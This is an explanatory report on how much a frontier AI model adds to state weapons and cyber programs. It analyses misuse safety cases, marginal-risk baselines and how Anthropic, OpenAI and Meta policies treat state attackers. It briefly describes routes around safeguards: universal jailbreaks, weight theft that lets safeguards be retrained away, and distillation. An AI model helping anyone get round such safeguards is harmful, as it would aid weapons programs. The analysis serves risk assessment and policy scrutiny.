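# How much a frontier AI model adds to state weapons and cyber programs that have alternatives

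## What does it mean to say a model adds little for a state?

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The companies that build these models publish reasons for believing that nobody will use them to cause a catastrophe, and those reasons mostly concern criminals, terrorists and lone individuals. State programs, meaning weapons development or cyber operations that a government runs or funds, get less attention. One justification is that a state gains little from any single company's model because it employs its own scientists and hackers and can get AI elsewhere. If this is true, a company can guard its model only against non-state users and still add little danger.

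### Safety arguments and the attackers they name

A misuse safety argument is a developer's reasoned case that people who use or steal its model will not cause unacceptable harm. The form comes from safety engineering. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) follows a UK Ministry of Defence standard in defining a safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a given application in a given environment. The paper describes two kinds of safety case for misuse. In an inability case, the developer shows that the model cannot do the dangerous thing. In a control case, the developer shows that safeguards stop attackers from accessing a dangerous ability the model has.

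A control case has to specify which attackers it covers, because a safeguard that stops a student may not slow down an intelligence service. In the UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, developers first write down what their safeguards must achieve and, preferably, which attackers they have in mind.

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) shows how much a safety argument can depend on which attackers it covers. Its hypothetical developer considers only novices, defined as individuals with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000. The developer hires testers to get dangerous answers out of the model, measures how long this takes them, and estimates how many novices would spend that much time before giving up. The testers only need to be more skilled than the novices. The case also depends on the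 safeguards staying in place, and its evidence for this is that no outsider seems both motivated and able to remove them. These steps no longer hold as written if the attackers include a capable state, because it can hire better people than the testers, does not give up after a few weeks, and may be able to steal the model and remove the safeguards.

So the developer makes states an excluded attacker, meaning that its argument does not claim the safeguards withstand them. This is honest, but the risk from states remains as part of the residual risk, the risk left after safeguards, and the developer needs a reason to accept it. One such reason is that states gain little from the model. This reason fits neither version of the safety case above, because it concedes that the model may be capable and that the safeguards may fail. It depends instead on what states already have.

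A state can gain from a model in two ways. Its staff can use the product through a website or programming interface, where the developer can watch for misuse, refuse requests and close accounts. Or the state can steal the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A July 2024 report by the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) explained that outsiders who hold the weights can retrain the model to remove its safeguards, run it on their own machines and pass it on, and that the developer can neither see this nor recall the model. The report was about weights that developers publish on purpose, but the same applies to stolen weights if the thief has the computers to run the model. A state might get very little from a monitored account if the developer refuses its most useful requests, and a great deal from a copy without safeguards, so a claim that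 the model adds little needs a separate defense for each route.

### Uplift, baseline and bottleneck

Uplift is the increase in what someone can achieve, or the saving in time and cost, that a tool brings. Suppose a courier needs eight hours to drive her round with a paper map, and six with a subscription navigation app. Compared with the map, the app gives her an uplift of two hours. But her phone came with a free app that gets her round in six hours and ten minutes. The baseline is whatever she has without the subscription, including the free app, so the subscription's marginal uplift is ten minutes. For an AI model, marginal uplift means uplift measured against everything the attacker could use without that one developer's model.

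Suppose the depot gives her only eighty parcels a day. Neither app lets her deliver more, because the depot is the bottleneck, the step that limits progress so that help elsewhere changes little. She still gets home earlier, though, and a firm with fifty couriers might need only forty. A bottleneck limits what a program produces, but help with other steps can still save time and staff.

Clymer and colleagues put the same idea into a formula for expected harm:

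U = R(with the assistant) − R(without it), where R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here a is the expected number of attempts in a year, D the damage from a successful one, p(t) the chance that an attempt succeeds after t hours of work, and f(t) the distribution of hours that attackers are willing to spend. Clymer and colleagues assume that the assistant changes only p. Holding the number of attempts fixed is a reasonable simplification for novices but a poor one for states. A hacking unit that already gets into most of its targets has a p close to one, so no model can raise it much. The unit could still gain by going after ten times as many targets, which raises a, or by doing more damage in each, which raises D, and looking only at whether a state could already do the thing misses both gains.

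How much a model adds depends as much on what a state could do without it as on what it can do with it. Researchers often measure uplift with controlled trials that compare participants using the model with others using existing tools, such as a search engine. A search engine is a fair baseline for a novice, but a government laboratory has senior staff, classified files and decades of test results. A trial on students is therefore weak evidence of how much a model would add to those resources.

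Bottlenecks differ between attackers too. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI and Nuclear Security* (2026) summarizes workshops in which nuclear security experts said the main bottleneck was access to high-quality nuclear material, and that hazardous knowledge mattered much less. The organizers focused on theft and sabotage at civilian sites and steered away from weapons development, partly because outsiders cannot assess it without classified information. A government that makes its own nuclear material faces a different bottleneck, so the finding does not apply to it.

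### Three claims that sound alike

Someone who says a frontier model adds little for a state may mean that it does not help the state at all. One government team that finishes a serious piece of work faster with the model is enough to refute that claim.

Saying that a model adds little for a state can also mean that the model helps, but no more than an alternative would. A government team that works fast with the model doesn't disprove this, because it might work just as fast with the alternative. Testing the claim requires comparing the model with the alternative on the work the state actually does, and showing that the state can get the alternative.

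The claim that a developer could not stop a determined state anyway is about the developer's safeguards, and it does not establish how little the model would add for that state. It could be true even of a model that would transform a weapons program. In that case, it would be a reason to strengthen the safeguards or to hold off on building the model.

The three are easy to confuse. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, notes that company policies generally set no thresholds for highly skilled, well-resourced attackers. It adds that these attackers "may receive less immediate value" from the tools, may pay more attention to international norms, and may also be the most able to do great harm. "Less" most naturally means less than a novice gets, which could be true even if the model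 were far better than anything else the state could obtain. The point about norms is separate, because it concerns what states want to do.

From here on, the claim at issue is the one about alternatives. Alternative access means any substitute for the model, and the argument relies on four of them:

- In-house expertise: the program's own scientists, engineers and operators do the work that the model would have helped with.
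- Domestic models: the state uses AI from companies or institutes in its own country.
- Open-weight models: the state downloads a model whose weights anyone can run and modify.
- Stolen or copied models: the state steals a developer's weights, or uses distillation, which means training its own model on another model's outputs to copy some of its abilities.

### Which state?

Not every government has all four. The United States and China have nuclear weapons, large cyber forces and the companies that build the leading models. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) lists noteworthy frontier models as of March 2025, and all eight developers are American or Chinese. Russia has weapons laboratories and experienced hacking units but no company on that list. North Korea has built nuclear weapons and trained capable hackers despite a small economy and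 poor access to advanced chips. Less capable governments have some chemists, a modest cyber unit and a budget that would not pay for one large data center, and the least capable have hardly any of this.

In this report, a less advanced state program has some staff, money and equipment but real gaps in expertise, computing power or domestic AI. Such a program may lack good alternatives to a frontier model, in which case the model could add a lot. The argument that "states have alternatives" can therefore be sound for the largest powers but fail for a program like this. A safety argument built around a novice with $30,000 does not cover it either, because the program has salaried staff, legal cover at home and years to work.

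### Where the idea of marginal risk came from

This reasoning comes from a 2023 debate over whether policymakers should restrict open foundation models, which are large general-purpose models with published weights. Critics of open release pointed out that such models could give users dangerous information. *Considerations for Governing Open Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) replied that the same information was often on Wikipedia. It called for the debate to focus on marginal risk, meaning how much open models increase risk relative to closed models or to older technology such as search engines.

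Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, turned this into a procedure. The analyst names the threat, including who the attackers are and what resources they have, then describes the risk and the defenses that exist without open models. The analyst then presents evidence that open models add to the risk, assesses how easily society could defend against the addition, and states the assumptions. The group of 25 included staff of Meta, GitHub and Hugging Face, companies with a stake in open release, but the procedure does not always favor openness. The group judged the marginal risk low for automated searches for software flaws, where well-equipped attackers already had tools, and considerable for fake sexual images of real people. They also checked seven earlier studies of misuse and found six incomplete. They cautioned that an incomplete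 study's failure to show that risk went up does not show that it didn't.

Within months, the US government's NTIA used the framework in its July 2024 report, which recommended monitoring open models without mandating restrictions on them (NTIA, 2024). NTIA also warned that the existence of other unsafe systems does not make it wise to distribute one more, a caution that applies equally to closed models.

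A developer that leaves states out of its safety argument asks what its closed model adds for a state attacker that already has open models. This reverses the 2024 question, which was what an open model added when closed models were already available.

By mid-2025, several leading developers had included some version of marginal risk in their safety policies. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) surveys those policies and describes two uses for the idea. The first is deciding which dangers a policy should cover. "Heightened marginal risk" is one of four features that qualify a danger, alongside severity, credibility and the speed or irreversibility of the harm. The example it gives is a model that lets low-skilled people build chemical weapons "previously restricted to well-resourced states". The harm in this example is that others gain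 a capability those states already have, so the states themselves would be counted as gaining little. But the Forum also describes these capabilities as limited to a small number of well-resourced actors, and most governments are not among them.

The other use is deciding how much risk is acceptable. The Forum contrasts a fixed baseline, such as the world of 2023, with one that moves as other models come out. This choice can determine how much a model is judged to add for a state before anyone examines the state's own program. A model much stronger than those of 2023 adds a lot against a 2023 baseline, but may add almost nothing against one that includes last month's releases. In 2025 the Forum's members had not agreed on which to use. Anthropic used a 2023 baseline for its initial assessments, while Microsoft counted the open-weight models currently available. *Open Problems in Frontier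 AI Risk Management* (2026) still describes developers' baselines as inconsistent. It also points to a similar rule in European transport, where a new system must pose no more risk than the existing state of the art. Mature industries like transport apply such tests against a fairly stable baseline, which frontier AI does not have.

Another problem with a moving baseline is what the Forum calls "risk creep". Suppose six developers in turn each release a model slightly better than the last. Each can truthfully report that its own model added little, yet a weapons program ends up with much better help than it had at the start. Marginal risk is what one developer's model adds to the risk that others already impose, and absolute risk is the total from models of that kind. In this example, every marginal risk is small, but the absolute risk has grown a good deal. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations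 for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) rejects comparison with every available model, on the ground that some models already in circulation lack adequate safeguards and can do significant harm. That seems right as a rule for what society should tolerate, but a developer deciding where to focus its effort still needs the comparison to know what difference its own model makes.

According to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), a model adds minimal risk if it only replicates abilities that are already cheap and accessible, but most current evaluations do not systematically measure models against such baselines. In practice, few developers could therefore say whether their model adds little for a state.

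## Why do developers' safety policies leave state attackers out?

In May 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wrote down the claim that states gain little and attached a test to it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) publicly committed the company not to train or release models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. These included deployment standards for misuse of the product and security standards for theft of the weights. At AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), the weights had to be well protected against most attackers, and Anthropic listed which attackers it meant.

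### An exclusion that depended on a test

The list included activist hackers, criminal groups, terrorist organizations, corporate spies, Anthropic's own employees, and state-sponsored hackers who use broad, untargeted methods. It excluded state programs that specifically target Anthropic, for instance with newly devised attacks or by compromising an insider, and about ten non-state groups with state-level resources or backing. The same government could therefore be in or out of scope, depending on whether it specifically targeted Anthropic.

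Anthropic left these groups out because it expected further testing to "confirm that the model would not meaningfully increase their ability to do harm". When it moved a model up to ASL-3, it did not yet know that states gained little. It ran that testing in parallel with the upgrade and could release the model only after finishing both. The company had to produce strong evidence that the model lacked the relevant skills, using versions without safety training and assuming that attackers might steal the weights. If it could not, it would treat the model as having crossed the next threshold.

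For weapons, the next threshold was CBRN-4, named after chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model reached it by substantially raising the development capabilities of "moderately resourced state programs (with relevant expert teams)", for example by designing novel weapons, substantially accelerating existing processes, or dramatically reducing technical barriers. Because these programs already had expert teams, the test measured what a model adds to in-house expertise, which is the right comparison for a state. Anthropic expected a model past this threshold to need ASL-4 safeguards. It had not yet specified them, but elsewhere in the policy it described ASL-4 security as protection against theft by state-level attackers. States would come into scope only once Anthropic could no longer rule out that they would gain a lot from a model.

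The test was supposed to check a claim about harm of any kind, but its thresholds above ASL-3 covered only weapons and the automation of AI research. Anthropic put cyber operations on a separate list for ongoing assessment, set no threshold for them, and allowed testing after release. A state hacking unit could therefore have gained a great deal from a model without triggering any stronger safeguard.

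The states best able to steal a model are not necessarily the moderately resourced ones in CBRN-4. A top program may often gain less from a model than a middling one because its experts are better, but it also has more laboratories and staff to turn good advice into results. A test on a middling program therefore doesn't show how much a top program would gain.

Anthropic set out which attackers were in and out of scope in version 2.0 of its safety policy, in October 2024, but did not add the threshold for state weapons programs until March 2025. Anthropic (2026) describes the March changes as minor updates in its online history of the policy.

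Version 2.2 also widened the explicit exclusion from "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" to every insider working for a state, along with any other employee who could get access to the systems that process the weights. Anthropic's reason was different this time. The weapons scenarios behind ASL-3 involve large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which Anthropic thought more likely to result from a universal jailbreak (a broadly effective way around the safeguards) than from theft. Because few employees could steal the weights, Anthropic thought they did not change the risk much. This may be right about those scenarios, but it has no bearing on how much a government would gain from weights that a bribed employee handed over.

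### How states dropped out of the weapons threshold

Anthropic rewrote the whole policy in February 2026. In earlier versions, the company had committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the research institute GovAI. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) instead has a table of capability thresholds, what Anthropic plans to do about each, and what it recommends for the industry as a whole.

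The rewrite replaced CBRN-4 with a row on novel chemical and biological weapons, which Anthropic also calls CB-2. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) kept that row's wording, but version 3.3 changed it in May. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, keeps the new wording.

| | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.1 (April 2026) | Version 3.4 (July 2026) |
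|---|---|---|---|
| Who gains | "moderately resourced state programs" with expert teams | "threat actors", for example "moderately resourced expert-backed teams" | "a well-resourced team" |
| What counts as help | Substantial uplift, including faster existing work | Significant help in making or obtaining a weapon and deploying it | Standing in for a world-leading specialist, from design through deployment |
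| Weapons | Chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear | Chemical, biological | Chemical, biological |
| What Anthropic expected or planned to do | ASL-4 safeguards | Safeguards at least as strong as ASL-3, over more uses | Safeguards at least as strong as ASL-3, over more uses |

The threshold had stopped mentioning states by February 2026, three months before the better-known rewording in version 3.3. An "expert-backed team" could still belong to a government, so dropping one word may not matter much. Other cuts in the same rewrite probably matter more. The rewrite removed radiological and nuclear weapons from the threshold, although a nuclear weapons program is the clearest example of a state program. It also removed the example about accelerating existing processes, and speed is one of the most likely gains for a program that already has experts.

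Anthropic's planned response to crossing the threshold also became milder. In 2025 it expected to respond to CBRN-4 with ASL-4 safeguards. Since February 2026, its own plan for the novel-weapons row has been to extend protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more kinds of use, identify the most worrying paths to a weapon, and send policymakers recommendations for detecting and responding to them. The ASL-3 security standard did not cover states that target the company. For the same row, Anthropic recommends that the industry as a whole go further and adopt safeguards that even well-resourced and well-staffed attackers would be unlikely to get around reliably.

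### Clarification or higher bar?

In version 3.1 of Anthropic's policy, a model crossed the novel-weapons threshold if it could "significantly help" attackers. In version 3.4, it has to "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that Anthropic considers the main barrier to developing such weapons. The model would have to enable a well-resourced team to do everything from designing the agent to deploying it, without recruiting one of the few world-leading specialists it would otherwise need.

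Version 3.1 did not define "moderately resourced." Footnotes in version 3.4 explain its new terms, and their example of a well-resourced team is one with "a program with millions of dollars available" and support from people with recent PhDs from top international programs. Anthropic says it has in mind teams that real attackers could realistically have. The small number of specialists means hundreds, and the comparison is with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023.

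A group with a few million dollars and some new PhDs could be a rich terrorist group, but the description also fits a less advanced state program fairly well. It doesn't fit the program of a major power, which may already employ the specialists the model is supposed to replace. A model that made those specialists twice as fast would help the program a lot, but it would not meet the definition because it would not supply expertise the program lacked. A gain in speed could count under CBRN-4, at least for moderately resourced states. In the system card (a published safety assessment) for its model Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic acknowledges that it is uncertain how much the model might speed up weapons development by people who already have expertise.

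The same system card presents the new wording as a clarification of what Anthropic had always meant. In the policy's changelog, however, Anthropic says it "revises" the threshold to better track the threat it is concerned about. In *Claude Opus 4.8*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz calls the change a revision and a weakening, because help that falls short of replacing a top specialist no longer counts. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, reaches the same conclusion about the threshold.

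Anthropic's defense is that its past arguments for why a model had not crossed the old threshold would also show that it had not crossed the new one. That would also be true if the new threshold were higher, since a model that falls short of the lower threshold must fall short of the higher one. A model that crossed the old threshold but not the new one would show that the threshold had been raised. Mowshowitz wants Anthropic to say so openly if that happens. As he understands it, it had not happened with Opus 4.8.

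He also doubts that a shortage of top specialists is the barrier that matters. He thinks a well-funded state operation would have a chance of developing a novel pathogen with only second-tier virologists. If so, a model that made those virologists more effective could help a government a lot while staying well below the threshold. He offers his view as a presumption, without evidence, and Anthropic's policy gives no evidence for the opposite view.

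Mowshowitz slightly overstates the change by calling the new threshold "strictly harder" to pass. Version 3.1 covered only weapons that could do damage "far beyond" that of COVID-19, while version 3.4 also covers weapons with consequences comparable to COVID-19's. But version 3.4 counts fewer kinds of help, and that narrower definition is likely to matter more for a state with its own experts.

### Top-tier states as a recommendation

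One row of version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy does mention powerful states. It concerns AI that can fully automate, or dramatically accelerate, the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields where fast progress could threaten international security, such as energy, robotics, weapons development and AI itself. For the industry as a whole, Anthropic recommends that developers show convincingly that their models do not make anyone much more likely to cause a catastrophe, including users "backed by top-tier states". The argument has to cover both use of the product and theft of the model weights. This recommendation has been in the policy since version 3.0.

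This standard is far stronger than anything in the 2025 policy, but Anthropic does not commit to meeting it. In its own column for the row, Anthropic lists ambitious research on security against "the world's best-resourced attackers", closer monitoring of its internal AI development, and published risk reports with outside review. It adds that it cannot by itself guarantee the safety of AI this advanced. For now, Anthropic also measures this row's threshold only for AI research, so a model that greatly accelerated a government's weapons laboratory would not cross it.

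Anthropic explains this as a collective action problem. If one developer paused to build better protections while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic says this has not happened yet but looks likely enough to prepare for. The recommendation would be pointless unless top-tier states might gain enough to cause a catastrophe, so the explanation does not imply that states gain little.

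Developers face a technical obstacle and a competitive one. Anthropic describes the security it is researching as unprecedented, and a company that delays its models to build such security may lose ground to rivals that don't. Better engineering could remove the technical obstacle, but the competitive one would remain until rivals or governments agreed on common rules. Anthropic's recommendation allows for such an agreement, since attackers bound by a credible industry-wide safety regime would not have to count as threats to one another's weights.

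### OpenAI and Meta

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds, High and Critical, for each danger the company tracks. In biology and chemistry, a model reaches High if it gives meaningful help to novices, meaning anyone with a basic relevant technical background, in creating known threats. OpenAI associates this with a higher likelihood and frequency of terror events "by non-state actors". It doesn't explain why it leaves states out of this threshold, but the mention of frequency suggests that it was thinking about the number of possible attackers. A model can reach Critical by enabling an expert, who could work for a government, to develop a highly dangerous novel threat. OpenAI would then halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards.

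The cyber thresholds do not specify any class of attacker. A model reaches High if it removes bottlenecks to scaling up cyber operations, for instance by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. OpenAI worries that this would increase the volume of existing kinds of attack, and a state hacking unit that is already successful could use such a model to carry out more of them. OpenAI's later *Frontier Governance Framework* counts both lower barriers to entry and a large increase in the impact of offensive operations as cyber risks.

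When OpenAI published that document, it said the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach. It was still applying the framework's thresholds in August 2026, when it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in a coming model called Astra.

OpenAI lists nuclear weapons among its research categories, which cover capabilities that do not yet meet its criteria for tracking, so they have no High or Critical threshold. It would consult the US government when deciding on stronger safeguards, partly because so much of the relevant information is classified.

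OpenAI's criteria for tracking a danger include a version of the low-uplift argument. The outcome must be "net new", meaning that nobody could already bring it about with existing tools and without frontier AI. OpenAI specifies that this means the outcome as described, including "at that scale, by that threat actor, or for that cost". A weapon that a state can already build would fail the test if the developer considered only whether the state could build it, but it could pass if the model let the state build it for a tenth of the cost. Whether the criterion excludes states therefore depends on how carefully the developer describes the outcome.

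Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* contains nearly the same criterion, and OpenAI credits Meta's earlier policy as a partial source for its own. Yet Meta's threat scenarios include both state and non-state attackers and distinguish between skilled and unskilled ones. Its chemical and biological scenarios range from small cells with low or moderate skill to a group with extensive resources that "can meaningfully accelerate the development of a novel biological agent". The last is close to what Anthropic dropped from its threshold in 2026, because it counts a gain in speed for people who are already capable.

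In 2025 Meta reserved its most serious threshold for a model that would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario. A model can hardly do this for a state with good alternatives, because the state could carry out the scenario another way. Under version 2 of Meta's policy, a model reaches the High threshold if releasing it could "substantially contribute" to a scenario, which can be true even when alternatives exist. The "uniquely enable" test remains one of two ways to reach the Critical threshold.

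A developer can consider states when judging how dangerous a model is without promising to stop them. At the Critical level, Meta commits to preventing theft of the weights "insofar as is technically feasible and commercially practicable", so a determined intelligence service might still steal them without Meta having broken its policy.

### Three reasons that need different evidence

Developers seldom distinguish among the three main reasons they give for concentrating on attackers other than states. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's safety policy excluded states that might hack the company because they would gain little uplift, and states that might recruit an employee because there were few possible thieves of that kind, although the same government could do both.

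A claim that uplift is low applies to a particular model and a particular set of attackers. Testing can refute it, and it may not hold for a better model, so a developer that relies on it has to keep testing. The strength of the 2025 arrangement was that the same policy included both the exclusion of state attackers and the test.

A developer may say that defense against state attackers is infeasible, or that one company cannot achieve it alone. This reason concerns what the developer can do, so it is no weaker if the model is very useful to states. But failing to protect a more useful model does more harm, so the developer still has to explain why it should build the model. Anthropic's explanation is that the world would be less safe if careful developers stopped and careless ones did not. This argument concerns competition between AI companies, and measuring what a weapons program gains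 from a model cannot settle it.

The remaining reason is that a model may greatly increase the number of people who can do serious harm. In version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic gave this reason for the threshold below CBRN-4, which concerned people with basic technical backgrounds. It added that it saw no clear reason to expect defenses to improve enough to compensate. The Frontier Model Forum pays attention to low-skilled users out of a similar concern, since a model might give them abilities that only a few states had before.

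This is a good reason to deal with novices first, but it does not show that the risk from states is small. Suppose a model gives each of 10,000 malicious novices a one in 100,000 chance of a successful attack, where before they had none. The expected number of successful attacks rises by 0.1. Suppose it also raises one state program's chance of producing a working weapon from 50 to 60 percent. The expected number of working weapons also rises by 0.1, and the state's weapon might be far more destructive. But a government that builds a weapon may never use it, while a terrorist who builds one probably intends to. The Forum also notes that highly skilled attackers may give more weight to international norms. The comparison depends on numbers that none of these policies provides.

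The policies compare as follows:

| Policy | Attackers covered | Reason for leaving states out, or limiting protection against them |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 2.2, theft of weights | Non-state attackers, and states using untargeted methods | Low uplift for states that target the company; few possible thieves among insiders |
| Anthropic, version 3.4, novel weapons | A "well-resourced team"; states neither named nor excluded | None given |
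| Anthropic, version 3.4, automated research | Everyone, including users backed by top-tier states, as an industry-wide recommendation | One company cannot guarantee this alone |
| OpenAI, biology and chemistry | Novices at High; experts of any kind at Critical | None given; concern at High is the frequency of non-state attacks |
| OpenAI, cyber | No class of attacker named | No exclusion |
| Meta | State and non-state attackers | No exclusion; protection against theft at Critical only as far as feasible and practicable |

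## When does an alternative cancel a model's uplift?

A developer that leaves states out on grounds of low uplift usually reasons that they already have something about as good as the model, so getting the model as well would add little. Establishing that premise takes evidence about particular states and alternatives. The inference from it fails in some ordinary cases, though it looks like common sense, so a developer could misjudge uplift even if it knew exactly how good every alternative was.

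### Two different subtractions

Write A for the set of tools a program already has, counting its scientists and its files as tools, and V(A) for the expected harm from a program with those tools. The marginal uplift of a model m is then

V(A with m) − V(A)

This is the subtraction in Clymer and colleagues' formula, with the attacker's other tools stated explicitly. For a weapon, V also includes the chance that the government ever uses it. Saved time and money also count, to the extent that the program uses them to make more or better attempts.

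Now suppose that one of the tools in A is a domestic model a, and call the rest B. Someone who says "they have a model just as good" is comparing V(B with m) to V(B with a). That would be the right comparison if the program had to give up one model to get the other, but it doesn't. A weapons laboratory that gets access to a foreign model keeps its own model and its own chemists, so the marginal uplift is

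V(B with a and m) − V(B with a)

The head-to-head comparison is a safe guide to this quantity only if a and m are substitutes, meaning that having both is no better than having the better of the two. In that case, a foreign model adds nothing if it is worse than the domestic one, and adds exactly the difference if it is better. Two navigation apps that use the same maps and traffic data are substitutes. If one app shows traffic and the other shows which entrance to use for parcels at each building, they are complements, because a courier does better with both than with either alone.

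If the program can ignore a tool that doesn't help, the head-to-head comparison may understate the model's uplift but cannot overstate it. A developer that relies on this comparison will therefore tend to err toward calling its own model harmless.

### A worse model that doubles the chance of success

Take an invented project with three steps, all of which have to succeed. The program has a domestic model and could also get a foreign one. Its chances of success are:

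| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Whole project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic model only | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.243 |
| Foreign model only | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.150 |
| Better model at each step | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.486 |

A program that uses the domestic model for the first two steps and the foreign model for the third doubles its chance of success, from 0.243 with the domestic model alone to 0.486. The third step is the bottleneck, and it is the only step at which the foreign model is better. A developer comparing the two models overall would miss this and conclude that the state has no use for the foreign one, because the foreign model is worse for the project as a whole and has a lower average across the steps, 0.53 against 0.70. That average is roughly what a general benchmark reports.

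Multiplying the three numbers assumes that the steps are independent, meaning that the foreign model does as well with the domestic model's work as with its own. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), which came out of a workshop, finds that most current risk models assume independence, rarely with any justification. Dropping the assumption takes a lot of work, because a risk model with five parameters has ten pairs that might depend on each other, and one with ten has forty-five.

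In the invented project, only severe dependence would change the conclusion. Suppose the foreign model has trouble using the domestic model's output and succeeds at the third step only 40 percent of the time. The project's chance of success is then 0.324, still a third higher than with the domestic model alone. The gain disappears only if the foreign model does no better at that step than the domestic model, which succeeds 30 percent of the time.

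Even two models with identical scores can be complements. Suppose each solves 60 percent of the problems at some step, and the program can recognize a wrong answer and try again with the other model. If their failures are independent, the program solves 84 percent of the problems (1 − 0.4 × 0.4). If they fail on the same problems, it still solves only 60 percent. A developer can't tell these cases apart from equal benchmark scores and would have to check which tasks each model gets wrong.

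A program's scientists can complement a model as well as substitute for it. A chemist who can spot a bad answer may get more out of a model than a novice who can't, in which case in-house expertise raises the model's uplift. The usual argument treats scientists only as substitutes.

### What has to be true of the alternative

For an alternative to cancel a model's uplift, all of these conditions have to hold:

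- The alternative exists for this program, and not just for states in general.
- It is as good as the model at the program's bottleneck.
- It costs the program no more than the model does in time, money, skill or secrecy.
- The program would actually use it.
- It does not combine with the model to do more than either does alone.
- It stays level with the model for as long as the model is in use.
- It does not itself come from the developer.

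When one of them fails, the developer loses that reason for saying the model adds little, but the model may still add little for another reason. For example, a program with no source of nuclear material gains little from a model that explains what to do with the material, whether or not it has another model.

Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) asked a similar question in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a GovAI policy brief. They examined when a developer could lower its safeguards to a competitor's level without increasing the total risk of misuse. Assuming the two models are equally capable, attackers would have to know about the competitor's model, be able to switch to it easily, and gain nothing extra from using both. Williams and colleagues consider the first two conditions questionable and the third unlikely to hold.

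The example in that argument was a terrorist seeking a biological weapon. A state is more likely to know what models exist, because it can pay people to test them, so the argument works better for states on that point. But a state can also more easily split a project between models. It might give the hard but innocent-looking work to a strong model with safeguards and the openly dangerous work to a weaker model without any.

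**The alternative must be as good as the model at the program's bottleneck.** A developer can test its own model, but it often has to judge the alternative from what other companies publish. Williams and colleagues warn that these companies' claims may be incomplete or exaggerated, and that developers find even their own models hard to assess. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it had not determined whether the model had definitely crossed the threshold for its stronger safeguards. A government's private model is even harder to assess because the developer may not know it exists. A developer that overrates the alternative will underestimate how much uplift its own model provides.

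A mediocre domestic model without safeguards could be good enough to cancel the uplift from a product that refuses many requests. If a state has stolen the model's weights, though, the alternative has to match everything the model can do.

**The alternative must be no more burdensome to use.** If running an open-weight model takes ten engineers and using a foreign product takes none, the product's uplift includes the labor of those ten engineers. The need for secrecy often favors the alternative, because a foreign developer can read what its users type. A program that has to hide its work may therefore be safer with a domestic model, even a slower one. This supports a developer's argument that alternatives cancel the uplift from its product, but not from stolen weights, which the state can run without the developer seeing.

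An alternative belongs in A only if the program **would use it**. A laboratory may distrust an open-weight model from a rival country, or its security rules may forbid the model. The same condition applies to m. If a program bars all foreign AI, a foreign model adds nothing to it, and the developer's conclusion is correct even if the program has no good alternative.

**The alternative stays level.** *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* also criticizes risk models for being static, since most describe one likely attack against defenses that are assumed not to change. A comparison between a model and an alternative can go out of date in the same way. Two models that are level in January may be far apart in June if one developer releases three upgrades and the other releases none. The gap can also close, which makes the uplift real but temporary. How much a temporary lead matters depends on the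 work. A hacking unit that finds software flaws six months before defenders do can use them in the meantime, but six months may make little difference to a weapons program that takes fifteen years. The workshop suggested updating risk models often, and a developer could update its list of alternatives often too.

**The alternative must not come from the developer.** Suppose a program's expected harm is 10 units with no help from a developer, 18 with an unauthorized copy of that developer's last model, and 20 with its new model. Measured against the copy, the new model adds 2 units. But the developer's work has added 10 in total, because the copy exists only because the developer built the original. A developer that counts copies of its models as alternatives is using its failure to secure one model to excuse the harm added by the next. Williams and colleagues list a company's own previous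 model as a possible baseline. That baseline is useful for tracking progress, but as evidence that a model adds little for a state, it has the same flaw as the copy.

### A small gain in a strong program

Describing a model's uplift as "little" can mislead even when all the comparisons are right. In another hypothetical case, the model raises a strong program's chance of success from 70 to 72 percent and a weak program's from 5 to 17 percent. The weak program would do one unit of harm if it succeeded, and the strong program would do ten because it has better equipment and more ways to deliver a weapon.

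| | Gain in chance of success | Harm if it succeeds | Added expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong program | 2 percentage points | 10 | 0.20 |
| Weak program | 12 percentage points | 1 | 0.12 |

The strong program adds more expected harm, even though the weak program's chances of success more than triple. An evaluator looking at success rates would worry about the weak program and probably describe the strong program's gain as within the margin of error. Most experiments would need a very large number of participants to detect a two-point change, and nobody can recruit thousands of weapons laboratories. A trial that finds "no significant uplift" for experts is therefore compatible with either row of the table.

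The result depends on the factor of ten. At a factor of six, the two programs would add the same amount. The result also depends on both governments being equally likely to use what they build. If the strong state were half as likely, perhaps because it fears retaliation, its figure would drop to 0.10, below the weak program's. Two weak programs like this one would together add 0.24. A developer doesn't need precise values for these quantities, but it does need to state its assumptions, because a safety argument is about harm, and a strong state's small gain in percentage points doesn't show that the added harm is small.

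### Which tools belong in the baseline?

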